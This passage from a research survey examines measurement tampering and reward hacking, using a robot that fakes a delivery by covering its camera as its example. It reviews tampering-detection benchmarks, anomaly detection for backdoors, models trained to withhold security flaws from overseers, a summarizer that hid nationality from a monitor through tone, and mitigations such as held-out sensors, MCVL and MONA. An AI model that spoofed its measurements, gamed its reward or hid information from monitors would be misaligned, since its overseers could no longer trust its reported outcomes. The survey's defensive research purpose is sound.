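| The protector overwrites the shine check so that it always returns 5, the value for a diamond | Diamond |
| The protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front | Rock, diamond |
| The protector overwrites the text description so that it always lists a diamond | Rock, diamond |
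| The robber takes the last object | Rock |

The program then prints the three measurements. The shine is 5 because of the overwritten check, the hardness is 5 because of the rock, and the description lists a diamond that is no longer there. This is a fake positive. In the matching real positive, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass at the end of the list, and the robber takes the glass and leaves the diamond.

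If the protector had forgotten to overwrite the description, the third measurement would have listed only a rock and contradicted the other two. Such mixed results are important for the most successful detection method. They make up 15% of the 20,000 untrusted training programs, alongside 40% real positives, 10% fake positives and 35% in which every measurement is negative. Roger and colleagues generated both the untrusted and trusted programs from 105 handwritten action templates. The 5,000 trusted programs come from the 29 templates that never lead to tampering.

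The test set leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. The parcel robot would produce such a case if it delivered the parcel and covered the lens anyway. A diamond detector should accept this case, while a tampering detector should reject it. Either detector would remove the incentive to fake a success. A high AUROC on this benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a method detects diamonds or tampering.

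### From a predictor to a detector

Most of the methods start by training a language model to predict the measurements from the text, in both trusted and untrusted cases. This model serves as a world model because it predicts what the sensors will show after a series of actions. Roger and colleagues then freeze it and fit a probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state and about the simplest possible reward head.

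| Method | Cases the probe should score high | Cases the probe should score low |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on trusted cases | Trusted, all measurements positive | Other trusted cases |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | All trusted cases | Untrusted cases with mixed measurements |
| Dirtiness probing | Trusted, all measurements positive | Untrusted, all measurements positive |
| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted, all measurements positive | Other trusted cases |

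A probe trained on trusted cases could learn to track either the diamond or the measurements, which is the ambiguity between the direct translator and the human simulator. The internal state is sure to contain the measurements because the model has learned to predict them. On the stories, this probe scored below 0.5, meaning it ranked fakes above real successes more than half the time.

Probing for evidence of tampering means training a probe to detect tampering rather than the diamond. In the vault, mixed measurements mean that something has interfered with a check, so these cases serve as examples of tampering without hand labeling. The probe learns to separate them from trusted cases, and is then tested on whether it also gives low scores to tampering that makes every measurement show success. Dirtiness probing relies on the weaker assumption that fake successes look less like trusted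 ones than real successes do.

Probing after concept erasure first removes the information about whether all measurements will be positive. It takes the average internal state of the untrusted positives, subtracts the average of the untrusted negatives, and deletes the resulting direction d from every state z:

z′ = z − (z·d / d·d) d.

Suppose the state contains only two numbers: m, which is 1 if all measurements will be positive, and t, which is 1 if the diamond is there. With four real positives for every fake one, the positives average (1, 0.8). If every negative lacks the diamond, the negatives average (0, 0). Deleting the direction (1, 0.8) leaves only t − 0.8m, which is 0.2 for real positives, 0 for negatives and −0.8 for fakes. A probe trained on trusted cases learns that higher values mean success, so it gives the fakes the lowest scores.

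With four fakes for every real positive, the remaining combination would instead be t − 0.2m. Trusted successes would then score 0.8 and stand out much more clearly from the negatives. This may explain why Roger and colleagues found that concept erasure beat the other methods when fakes were common relative to real successes.

Exclusion fine-tuning adjusts the whole model. One of the model's outputs predicts whether all measurements will be positive, and the others each predict a single measurement. The single-measurement outputs train on every case, but the combined output skips untrusted cases in which all measurements were positive. Those cases include the fakes, which would train the combined output to score tampering as success. Its only remaining positive examples are trusted cases, in which the diamond is there.

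On the diamonds, the method reached an AUROC of 0.89, but a simpler version that left out the untrusted positives reached 0.90. Training the single outputs on those cases was central to the reasoning behind the method, so that reasoning probably doesn't explain the result.

### How close the methods came to the ceiling

The AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.86 in the next table are the 2023 results as quoted in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). Roger and colleagues also report 0.93 for the same probe on the diamonds.

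| Dataset | Best method | AUROC, real against fake | Ceiling from true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Evidence of tampering | 0.93–0.95 | Somewhat higher |
| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering | 0.86 | Very close to 1 |
| Text properties | Evidence of tampering | Above chance and the simple baselines | Well above the best method |
| Function correctness | Simple baselines | Low | Low, but well above the baselines |

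The current version of the paper gives two incompatible accounts of the diamond result. In the main results, Roger and colleagues write that no method comes close to the ceiling. However, a summary table lists four methods as coming close to matching it, and the discussion describes the results on diamonds and stories as "almost matching" it. For diamonds, an AUROC of 0.95 is at most 0.05 below the ceiling, but if the ceiling were 0.99, the probe would still misrank five times as many pairs as one at the ceiling. For stories, "almost matching" overstates the result, because an AUROC of 0.86 means misranking about one pair in seven, while a probe with true labels makes almost no mistakes.

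When Daniels and colleagues reran the same probe, it reached 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories. They suspect random differences in the training of the underlying predictor caused the change, and warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. The method may therefore be better than the 2023 figures suggest, but small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better than another.

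The failures on the other two datasets are hard to interpret. The models predicted measurements with an AUROC above 0.9 for diamonds and stories, but only 0.75 to 0.84 for text properties and functions. If a model can't predict whether a function will pass its tests, its internal state may contain little information about whether the function is correct.

The models may have achieved the diamond result mostly by relying on patterns in the templates. Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords and common words in the programs with arbitrary letters, which should have made the models' knowledge of Python nearly useless, but the results hardly changed. The detectors did work about equally well on programs with action templates missing from their training data, though the same people had written those templates in a similar style.

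### Evidence from failed tampering

Roger and colleagues are hopeful about detecting tampering because it is fragile, as in the earlier case of the two covered cameras. A failed attempt to tamper can leave sensors that contradict each other, which a failed delivery does not. Contradictory readings are therefore examples of tampering, and a probe trained on them may generalize to tampering that succeeds.

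The two datasets on which the probe did best have this property. In the other two, mixed measurements can occur without tampering, because an honest programmer's faulty function often passes some tests and fails others. This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because those two datasets are also the ones where measurement prediction was poor.

The number of examples depends on how often tampering fails. Suppose an agent tries to fool three sensors, and its success with each is independent of its success with the others. The table gives the expected results of 1,000 attempts.

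| Chance of fooling each sensor | All three fooled | Mixed measurements | None fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 729 | 270 | 1 |
| 99% | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 997 | 3 | 0 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

As the agent gets better at tampering, fake successes become more common and the examples that could expose them disappear. Rewarding the agent for consistent measurements during training speeds this up. An exact spoof that never fails corresponds to the last row, so the probe has no examples of it and has to generalize from cruder spoofs.

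Designers could produce the missing examples themselves. Roger and colleagues suggest that people stage partial tampering, which should be much easier than fooling every sensor at once. In the stockroom, for example, someone could hang the photograph over one of two cameras. The researchers also suggest training a copy of the agent in a safe setting with a smaller penalty for inconsistent measurements, so that it tampers carelessly.

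A probe can also learn to predict the wrong thing from contradictions. In one version of the stories, Roger and colleagues added a passage stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be signs of tampering. The probe for evidence of tampering then failed, apparently because it had learned to predict whether anyone would notice the tampering. Like the human simulator, such a probe would give a perfect fake a good score. Training a whole new model to predict evidence of tampering worked much better, with AUROCs of 0.9 to 0.95 in some versions, perhaps because that model hadn't already learned to focus on what the auditor would see.

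A reader of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the post that announced the work, objected that people can't build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want advanced AI to do. Roger and colleagues partly agree. They think the approach suits tasks with concrete, short-term results, such as running a power plant, but would not help people judge research whose value becomes clear only much later. Parcel delivery suits the approach because a scale, a second camera and a barcode reader could all check the same outcome.

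### Two classifiers that disagree

Daniels and colleagues propose ACE, a method that does not need examples of failed tampering. It trains two classifiers to both fit the trusted labels. It treats the untrusted cases as unlabelled, finds those on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on them. Ideally, one classifier learns to track the measurements and the other learns to track whether the diamond is present.

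Two classifiers can disagree about almost anything, so ACE adds two assumptions. The first is that the two should differ on at least a set share of untrusted cases, here 10%, which was also roughly the share of fakes. The second is that they should differ in only one direction. A fake positive combines good measurements with a bad outcome, so ACE trains the classifier meant to track the diamond to output "no" in the disputed cases.

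On the diamonds, ACE scored within 0.01 of the 0.985 that Daniels and colleagues measured for the evidence probe. On the stories, ACE did worse than the probe but much better than the simple baselines. It used none of the measurements from untrusted cases, so Daniels and colleagues suggest it for agents that never leave traces of failed tampering.

This changes the case of the exact spoof, but only for a head that can read a difference in the latent state. ACE needs recordings of the spoof but no labels for them. If the parcel robot's recordings contained no spoofs, requiring the two classifiers to disagree on 10% of them would force the second to reject genuine deliveries. Daniels and colleagues can estimate a suitable minimum disagreement rate from how the loss behaves, but they used true labels to choose their estimation rule. They also warn that the classifiers may disagree over an irrelevant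 feature.

### Quirky language models

In Roger and colleagues' experiments, it was uncertain whether the predictor represented the outcome at all. This was much less doubtful for the models that Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. On addition questions, for example, the model accepted a sum under Bob's name only if its first digit was one too high. They produced 96 quirky models, one for each combination of 12 datasets and 8 language models.

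They then fitted probes to the model's internal states on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. A probe could fit Alice's data by tracking either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, but only a probe that tracks the correct answer still works on Bob's. The vault example has the same ambiguity, with a tampered measurement in place of a wrong answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovered:

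(probe's AUROC − AUROC of the untruthful answers) / (AUROC of the truthful answers − AUROC of the untruthful answers).

The best method recovered 89% of the gap, and 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The gap ran from an average AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, so 75% corresponds to about 0.79. That is a substantial recovery of correct answers, but the method still puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

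These results show that a model's internal state can encode the correct answer even when its output is wrong, and that a simple probe trained on trusted cases often finds it. Probes on middle layers generalized more predictably than probes on late layers. The models had been trained directly on the correct answers under Alice's name, whereas learning only to predict images may not require a world model to represent the outcome.

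### Later results with anomaly detectors

Mallen and colleagues also tried ARC's idea of detecting unusual processing instead of reading out the truth. They described each case by a list x of the probe outputs from every layer, calculated the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists for Alice's easy questions, and measured the distance

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This distance is large when a case differs from the trusted cases in a way that they rarely differ from each other. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob in training.

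That figure didn't hold up well in harder tests. Every trusted prompt had contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by noticing a different name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used 16 names for each type of character and tested the detectors on names that were absent from the trusted data. Detection got worse or stayed the same on all but one task. Results also varied greatly between two language models. The table gives average AUROCs across their detectors.

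| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication and squaring (average) | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On the population and sentiment tasks, Llama learned to answer differently under the two types of name, so the detectors missed a real change in behaviour. They worked well mainly when the model's average internal states for the two types were far apart. Different detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The scores of two detectors based on internal states had a correlation of 0.97, so running both would add little protection.

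EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky-model work, called the results discouraging and made the project a lower priority. The group's earlier post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, reported that its new detectors, which estimate how parts of the network affect the answer, did not consistently beat detectors that looked only at internal activity. For the parcel robot, this means that an unusual cause need not produce an unusual latent state, since a covered lens could change a few numbers to which the detector gives little weight.

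In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects its confidence in an answer, instead of comparing internal states. If two answers depend on the same learned mechanism, confidence in both should rise and fall together. They count an answer as an anomaly if its changes in confidence do not match those of any trusted case.

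They tested this mostly on backdoors, responses to a hidden trigger that an attacker has trained into a network. For example, a checkerboard pattern might make an image classifier answer "airplane". On a benchmark of image backdoors, their method averaged 0.93 on a combined measure of defence, where a perfect defence scores 1. The next best method averaged 0.83. For language models, their method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of backdoor, including some built to make the internal states look normal.

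This is the strongest recent result for anomaly detection, and it covers a case in which comparing internal states fails. The method doesn't help with a reward head that reads only the current image, because every change to the head's weights affects the scores of a delivery and an exact spoof equally. It could detect the spoof only if it included a part of the network that processes the history, such as the world model. Backdoors may also be easier to isolate, because an attacker adds them to a network that already works normally, while a world model may predict the image from a covered lens using much of the same machinery it uses for ordinary scenes.

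### Test models that resist

A detection method that works on an easy test model may fail on a harder one, because its success may be due more to the model's weakness than to the method's strength. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026), Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues argue that hidden knowledge was too easy to extract from many earlier test models, sometimes after a few turns of questioning or a little unrelated training.

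They built models that search computer code for security flaws and withhold the ones a weaker overseer would probably miss. A useful test model, in their view, should do three things:

- report what the overseer could find anyway;
- keep withholding the rest when people try to extract it;
- retain the withheld knowledge, so that a failed attempt to extract it means something.

The experiment used 500 code samples with one flaw each, half of them easy and half hard. On the hard test samples, the original model found about 71% of the flaws and the overseer found about 8%. On the easy ones, they found 98% and 91%. A model that reported only the flaws the overseer could find would therefore look almost fully competent on easy samples but leave out most of the flaws it could find in hard ones.

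Finke and colleagues' strongest model resisted extraction much better than earlier test models, while still reporting easy flaws and retaining its knowledge of hard ones. It did not resist every form of further training, and they expect that new methods could defeat it. The experiments involve no sensors or tampered measurements, so they don't provide a new AUROC for spoofed successes. But the results weaken the case for optimism based on the quirky models, which were not trained to prevent probes from finding the truth.

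### From probes to planners

In most of these experiments, the language model's input contains the evidence of tampering. A vault program, for example, includes the lines that overwrite the checks, and the model can attend to them at any later point. A reward head's input may lack such evidence. The experiments therefore mainly test the last of the three conditions for a lower score, whether a probe uses the difference, so their AUROCs are results for a favourable case.

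The vault programs, stories and quirky models were also built for the experiments. Roger and colleagues did not train any agent to tamper, and they did not build their datasets by searching for cases that a detector would miss. With a threshold meant to let 5% of fake positives through, the evidence probe let through 3.8% of the diamond fakes. That error rate is low on a fixed dataset, but a planner that can choose how to tamper has an incentive to choose a method from that 3.8%.

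A reward head with an AUROC of 0.95 can still often score a spoof above a real success when a planner compares many plans. For a rough estimate, suppose the scores of real successes and spoofs follow two bell curves of equal width. The average real success then scores 2.33 standard deviations above the average spoof. A single spoof outscores a real success 5% of the time, but the highest-scoring of 100 different spoofs does so about 56% of the time if their scores vary independently. Real spoofs would often resemble one another, which would lower that figure, but a planner may compare thousands of plans.

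Training a policy on a detector's scores could produce the same effect more gradually, as with the wrong-drawer failures in *CriticHack*. Roger and colleagues propose testing this by training an agent that has an incentive to tamper and discarding the cases the detector scores as most suspicious. They would then check whether the agent does more of the task or learns to tamper in ways the detector doesn't flag.

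## Design choices that could separate appearance from outcome

The designers of the parcel robot can change the reward head's inputs, the information in the latent state, the criteria for reward labels, and the benefit of spoofing to the planner. Re-rendering images, basing rewards on histories or beliefs, training the latent state differently, and labeling by outcome each change at least one of these. Designers can also add sensors or checks, compare several heads, or restrict what the agent learns and how far ahead it plans. As before, suppose that carrying the parcel succeeds 80% of the time and that covering the lens produces a perfect image of success 95% of the time.

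### A second camera

Suppose the designers mount a second camera on the stockroom wall and give the head both images. A photograph over the first lens is no longer an exact spoof, because the wall camera shows the parcel on the floor. If the head scores contradictory images at 0, a successful spoof requires the robot to cover both lenses. Suppose it covers the first lens successfully 95% of the time and, when it does, the second 80% of the time. The double spoof then works in 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of attempts, which is low enough that the planner carries the parcel, even though the head would give two perfect photographs a full score. If practice raises the robot's success with the second lens above about 84%, the planner covers both lenses instead.

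The head also has to learn to use both images. If nobody covers a lens in the training data, the cameras always agree, and a head that reads only the first camera fits the labels perfectly. Suppose the head gives a score of w when only the first camera shows the parcel on the shelf, 1 − w when only the second does, and 1 when both do. Any w between 0 and 1 fits the data. With w = 0.5, covering the first lens is worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 and the planner carries the parcel, but with w = 0.9 it is worth 0.855 and the planner covers the lens. The designers can prevent this by staging recordings in which a photograph covers one of the lenses and labelling them as failures.

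A new sensor helps only if it measures something that the old ones miss. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, makes this point about rewards in general, noting that a program can compute an object's distance from position data but needs other evidence to judge whether the object is clean. For the same reason, detecting the dummy box takes a scale rather than another camera.

### Held-out sensors

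The designers could instead use the wall camera as a held-out sensor, keeping it out of the robot's inputs and training data so that only they see its images. A robot that has learned to cover its own lens has had no reason to learn to cover the wall camera too, so that camera will probably show the parcel on the floor.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a counterexample for when people label the training data using the held-out images. The head could become a human simulator that predicts every sensor's readings, including those of the held-out sensor. Suppose the training data contains only the first three cases below.

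| Case | Is the parcel on the shelf? | Would both cameras show it there? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Failure in plain view | No | No |
| Photograph over the robot's lens | No | No |
| Photographs over both lenses | No | Yes |

Either rule fits all the labels, but a head that has learned the second gives the double spoof a full score. That head doesn't need the wall camera's image as an input if it can predict the image from the latent state. ARC argues that predicting every sensor may take little more computation than predicting one. The model might see the extra camera or infer its position from what people did earlier. Even if it isn't sure the camera exists, it can predict what such a camera would show and assume that the person will see it.

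The labels from the wall camera are still an improvement, because the robot now has to spoof two cameras instead of one. Training on these labels teaches the head to reject a photograph placed over the robot's own lens, and encourages the model to keep the parcel's position in the latent state.

If the designers use the wall camera's images only to audit the finished robot, the head has no labels from which to learn the second rule. But repeated audits can select for spoofs that pass. Suppose 20% of retrained robots actually deliver, 80% use a spoof, and 5% of the spoofs also pass the wall-camera audit. If the designers keep retraining until a robot passes, the chance that it uses a spoof is 0.04/(0.20 + 0.04), or about 17%.

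The designers could also move the camera. If it could be at any of ten positions, and the robot can't detect which and has time to cover only one, faking a success works in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5% of attempts. A related proposal is to train the world model on cameras in random positions, then use it to predict what a camera in any other position would show. ARC objects that all the training images come from real cameras, so the model may make strange predictions when it has information implying that a camera doesn't exist. And if the robot covers every camera it finds, the accurate prediction for an imaginary camera may also be a photograph of success.

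### Sensors available only during training

Some sensors are practical in a laboratory but too fragile or expensive for everyday use. *Privileged Sensing Scaffolds Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Springer and colleagues, 2024) calls these privileged sensors and presents Scaffolder, a method that uses them only during training. Scaffolder extends DreamerV3 by training two world models, one that receives only the ordinary sensors and a second that also receives the privileged ones. The reward head that trains the actor reads the latent state of the second model.

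Each step of an imagined rollout works as follows:

1. The actor chooses an action from the ordinary latent state, because this is all it will have after training.
2. The better-informed model predicts its next latent state, and the reward head scores that state.
3. A decoder predicts from that state what the ordinary sensors would show.
4. The ordinary model uses this prediction to compute its own next latent state.

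Across ten simulated robot tasks, Scaffolder closed 79% of the performance gap between DreamerV3 trained on the ordinary sensors alone and a version that had the privileged sensors both during and after training. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a block using only touch and the position of its gripper, and it learned to search the table in a spiral. Training Scaffolder took roughly 30–40% longer than training DreamerV3.

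In the stockroom, the privileged sensor could be a scale under the shelf, and rewards could be based on its readings. When the robot covers its lens with a photograph, the scale still registers an empty shelf, so a head trained on such cases gives the photograph a score of 0. The actor learns that covering the lens brings no reward, and it continues to avoid doing so after the designers remove the scale.

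A planner that searches for actions after deployment still needs a reward head, and that head can use only the ordinary latent state. At best, it can use the robot's history to estimate what the scale would have shown. It can detect a covered lens this way, but it can't distinguish picking the parcel from picking an identical dummy box, even though it was trained with scale readings.

Scaffolder also trains the ordinary latent state to reconstruct the privileged readings. If those readings came from a scale, this would train the latent state to retain information about a glued photograph and the parcel's position, which predicting camera images alone does not do.

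This works only if the ordinary sensor history contains the evidence. In the block-picking task, two other methods that tried to infer privileged information from the ordinary sensors did badly, because the gripper's position usually gives little information about where the block is. The results show that privileged sensors improve learning, but none of the ten tasks was designed around a spoof, so they don't show that these sensors stop an agent from faking success.

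### Checks that reveal the outcome

In *Training Robots to Evaluate Robots*, Huang, Hu and Jayaraman (2022) trained robots to check outcomes through physical interaction, as a person pulls on a door to see whether it is locked. They based the reward on the result of the check. In one task, a simulated hand had to close a door and turn a latch hidden behind it. The four handles on the front looked identical, so each image was consistent with four latch positions.

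The researchers first trained an image classifier and used it to train a policy for the task. This policy produced failures that looked like successes. They then trained a second policy on these failures and on real successes, such as properly locked doors, and rewarded it for making the two look different in the final image. It learned to pull on the door, which opened only if it was unlocked. They then trained the task policy again, with most of its reward depending on the image taken after the second policy had acted. The classifier didn't change, but success and failure now looked different in that image.

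The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded. In the fourth column, the robot also ran the check while doing the task and tried again if the check failed.

| Task | Reward from images alone | Reward after a check | Checks during the task too | Reward from the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locking a door (simulated) | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Stacking blocks of unequal weight (simulated) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
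| Tightening a screw (real robot) | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

For the parcel robot, the check could be a wiper that sweeps the lens before the camera takes another picture. The photograph and the delivery produce the same image before the sweep, but usually not afterwards. If the wiper removes the photograph nine times in ten, covering the lens is worth 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.10, while carrying the parcel is still worth 0.80, so the planner carries the parcel even with a head that reads only the current image.

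The wiper doesn't have to be very reliable. If it removed the photograph only one time in five, covering the lens would be worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, still less than the 0.80 for carrying the parcel. But this holds only if the robot gets no reward before the check. If the first and second images counted equally toward the reward, covering the lens would be worth 0.95 + 0.76 = 1.71 and carrying the parcel 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, so the planner would cover the lens.

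The robot can also spoof the check. It could glue the photograph down or jam the wiper. A dummy box passes the wiper test without tampering, so the designers would have to add a weighing step, and the robot might then put a stone in the dummy. If the same planner carries out the check and is rewarded for passing it, it may also choose to wipe too gently. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by training the check separately and rewarding it for distinguishing successes from failures. However, they trained it on failures from the first task policy, so it might miss a trick that a later policy discovered.

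Checks can also be inaccurate and need many examples. The check for the block towers classified only 85% of cases correctly, partly because even a stable tower can fall when the robot pokes it. It needed about 7,000 stable towers as examples, while the check for locked doors needed 110 examples and the check for tightened screws needed one.

ARC also considered letting an AI search for an experiment that reveals tampering. But the experiment could create the evidence itself, for example by damaging a working camera. The designers might therefore trust only short experiments, on the assumption that undoing a spoof takes less time than creating one. ARC imagines a case where 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. A simple spoof of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to undo, so a short experiment exposes it. An elaborate spoof of 3,100 steps takes 300 steps to undo, while setting up the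 simple spoof in an untouched stockroom takes only 200. Judged by the shortest experiment that produces suspicious evidence, the stockroom with the elaborate spoof therefore looks safer than the untouched one.

### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble is a group of heads trained from different random starting weights. Training on the labels makes the heads agree on familiar images, but they may generalize differently to unfamiliar ones. The designers can lower the score when the heads disagree, for example by subtracting the standard deviation of their scores from the average. Suppose five heads score an image of a crooked photograph at 0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.26, so the final score is about 0.34. This penalty makes it harder for the planner to exploit one head's mistake about an unusual image.

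The penalty can't separate an exact spoof from a real delivery if the heads take only the current image as input. Each head gives the photograph and the delivery the same score, by the equal-score argument, so the average and standard deviation are also the same. The photograph is also familiar, because it matches an image of a real success. Adding correctly labelled spoofs to the training data would only lower all the heads' scores together.

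Reward heads that read a latent state could disagree about the photograph if that state encodes the difference between the photograph and a real delivery. One head might rely on the image and another on the parcel's position. But if the training data contains no spoofs, all of them may rely on the image. An ensemble of world models has a different weakness, because its members may disagree at first about what covering the lens will do but will agree once the robot has practised it.

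Designers can also use a reward classifier's uncertainty to choose which additional cases a person should label. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes robots that do this, which reduces the number of examples of success people have to supply before training. But a classifier that is confident about real deliveries is equally confident about an exact spoof, so this method wouldn't select the photograph for labeling. Sending a clerk to check the shelf at random times would work better, because the checks wouldn't depend on the classifier's confidence.

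### Rejecting experiences that lead to worse behaviour

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, June 2026) describes MCVL, a method that uses the agent's current reward function to judge each new experience the agent might learn from.

When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from its reward head's prediction, the program makes two copies of the agent. It trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores the behaviour of both copies with the original agent's reward head and estimate of later rewards. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the program discards the experience and restarts the episode.

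This works only if the agent already has a reasonable idea of its task, so the researchers began with data free of false rewards. For four grid worlds, they removed the opportunity to cheat during early training. For three simulated robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false rewards. The table lists the robots' triggers in the simulator's units.

| Robot | Trigger | False reward | What it represents |
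|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, with four legs | Contact force above 400 at a forward speed above 3.5 | 10 times the contact force | A motion sensor overloaded by hard impacts |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Front tip below −0.23 at a forward speed above 6 | 1 for each millimetre below zero | A speed sensor too close to the ground |
| Reacher, a jointed arm | 15 steps in a row in one small region | 50, once | A hidden button that changes the reward |

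In all seven tasks, MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary learners pursued the false rewards. Training the three robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual.

A simpler method, freezing the reward head after early training and ignoring all later rewards, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But in one run with Ant, the policy found movements that the frozen head scored far above anything the robot could achieve, and the policy's actual performance collapsed. An ensemble of reward heads might have caught that error if the movements were unfamiliar enough for the heads to disagree.

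In the simulated sensor malfunctions, the false bonus enters the reward directly, so the reward head doesn't predict it. By contrast, if the parcel robot's labels come from its camera, a perfect photograph earns a reward of 1, which is exactly what an image-based head predicts. Because the predicted and received rewards match, the program accepts the experience without comparing the two copies.

One of the grid worlds did include misleading observations. The agent had to water tomatoes, but if it stepped onto a bucket, every cell appeared to contain a watered tomato. MCVL avoided this trap only when the program compared the two copies using a model that tracked the real tomatoes. The parcel robot would also need a model that tracks the real parcel.

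Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the same information. If the agent's estimates of total reward are never wrong by more than ε, MCVL rejects every checked experience that would lower the true total by more than 2ε and none that would raise it by more than 2ε. Suppose an image-based head gives covering the lens a value of 0.95 when its true value is 0. Then ε would be at least 0.95, and with true values between 0 and 1, the guarantee would exclude nothing.

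### Short horizons and approval

In the earlier example, covering the lens takes five steps, and only the last changes the image. An agent trained only on immediate rewards has no incentive to take the first four. But it also has no incentive to walk towards the parcel, so it needs another source of guidance. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) combine the immediate reward with approval from an overseer, who judges how useful each action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this approval on what the action actually leads to.

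One of their tests, Camera Dropbox, closely resembles the photograph problem. An agent in a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole, and its task is to push in only one. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step. If it first blocks the camera with a box, it can then push both boxes into the hole. The second box always earns more than the extra steps lose, because an episode lasts at most 50 steps and the step penalties therefore total at most 0.5.

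Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval from a policy that did the task as intended. With a horizon of one step, the agent didn't learn to block the camera. As they lengthened the horizon, blocking became more common. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but there was still a range of horizons in which it succeeded without blocking the camera. They could also use MONA to retrain a policy that had already learned to block the camera every time.

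Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports final rates for neural network policies from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. Policies trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. Policies trained with MONA cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

That approval came from an exact calculation, which wouldn't be available for a real stockroom, so Heath replaced it with learned classifiers that predicted intended and cheating behaviour. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for just 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so it may not have learned enough to cheat or to do the task. The result doesn't show that learned approval would stay safe with full training.

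MONA doesn't prevent a spoof that takes a single step. Suppose the photograph hangs beside the lens and one command slides it in front. If the resulting image earns a reward of 1 and the overseer's approval is −0.5, the total is 0.5. If the next step towards the parcel earns no reward and has an approval of 0.3, its total is 0.3, so the robot slides the photograph in front of the lens instead. Farquhar and colleagues recommend choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

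Approval based on outcomes can bring the problem back. In another of their tests, a language model summarized a loan application and then decided from the summary whether to grant the loan. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. When a summary's approval depended on the decision a fixed model made from it, the summarizing model learned to convey nationality through its tone. For the same reason, DreamerV3's estimate of later rewards couldn't serve as approval for the parcel robot. If the reward head scores the photograph highly, that estimate will be high for the steps that prepare the spoof.

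A short horizon can also prevent the agent from discovering good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future agents whose plans people may not understand. They don't recommend it for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first measure.

Both MCVL and MONA change what the agent pursues, not what its reward head can see.

### The choices compared

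In the last column, "exact spoof" means a spoof that matches a real success on the robot's original sensors. The last four rows are the measures from earlier in the parcel example.

| Design choice | Changes what reaches the head? | Changes what the latent state keeps? | Changes what the labels reward? | Changes what the planner can gain? | Works against an exact spoof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
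| Second camera | Yes | Yes, if the model predicts both views | Only if the labels use it | Yes, if fooling both is harder | Yes, unless the spoof fools both |
| Held-out sensor used for labels | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes | If the latent state shows the spoof and the sensor isn't fooled |
| Privileged training sensor | During training only | Yes | Only if the labels use it | Yes, through what the actor learns | If the ordinary history shows the spoof |
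| Revealing check | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the spoof survives the check |
| Ensemble with a penalty | No | No | No | Less from unfamiliar inputs | No, if the heads read only the current image |
| MCVL | No | Not directly | Filters the experiences | Less from surprising false rewards | Only with a model that tracks the outcome |
| MONA | No | No | Adds approval | Nothing from later rewards | If the spoof takes several steps and the overseer doesn't approve them |
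| Outcome labels | No | Yes, if reward errors train it | Yes | Yes | If the latent state keeps the difference |
| History-based or belief-based reward | Yes | No | No | Yes | If the history shows the spoof and the reward function uses it |
| Different training for the latent state | Yes, if the head reads it | Yes | No | Only if the head or the predictions change | Only if the head uses the difference |
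| Re-rendered images | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | In a simulator that can restore the scene |
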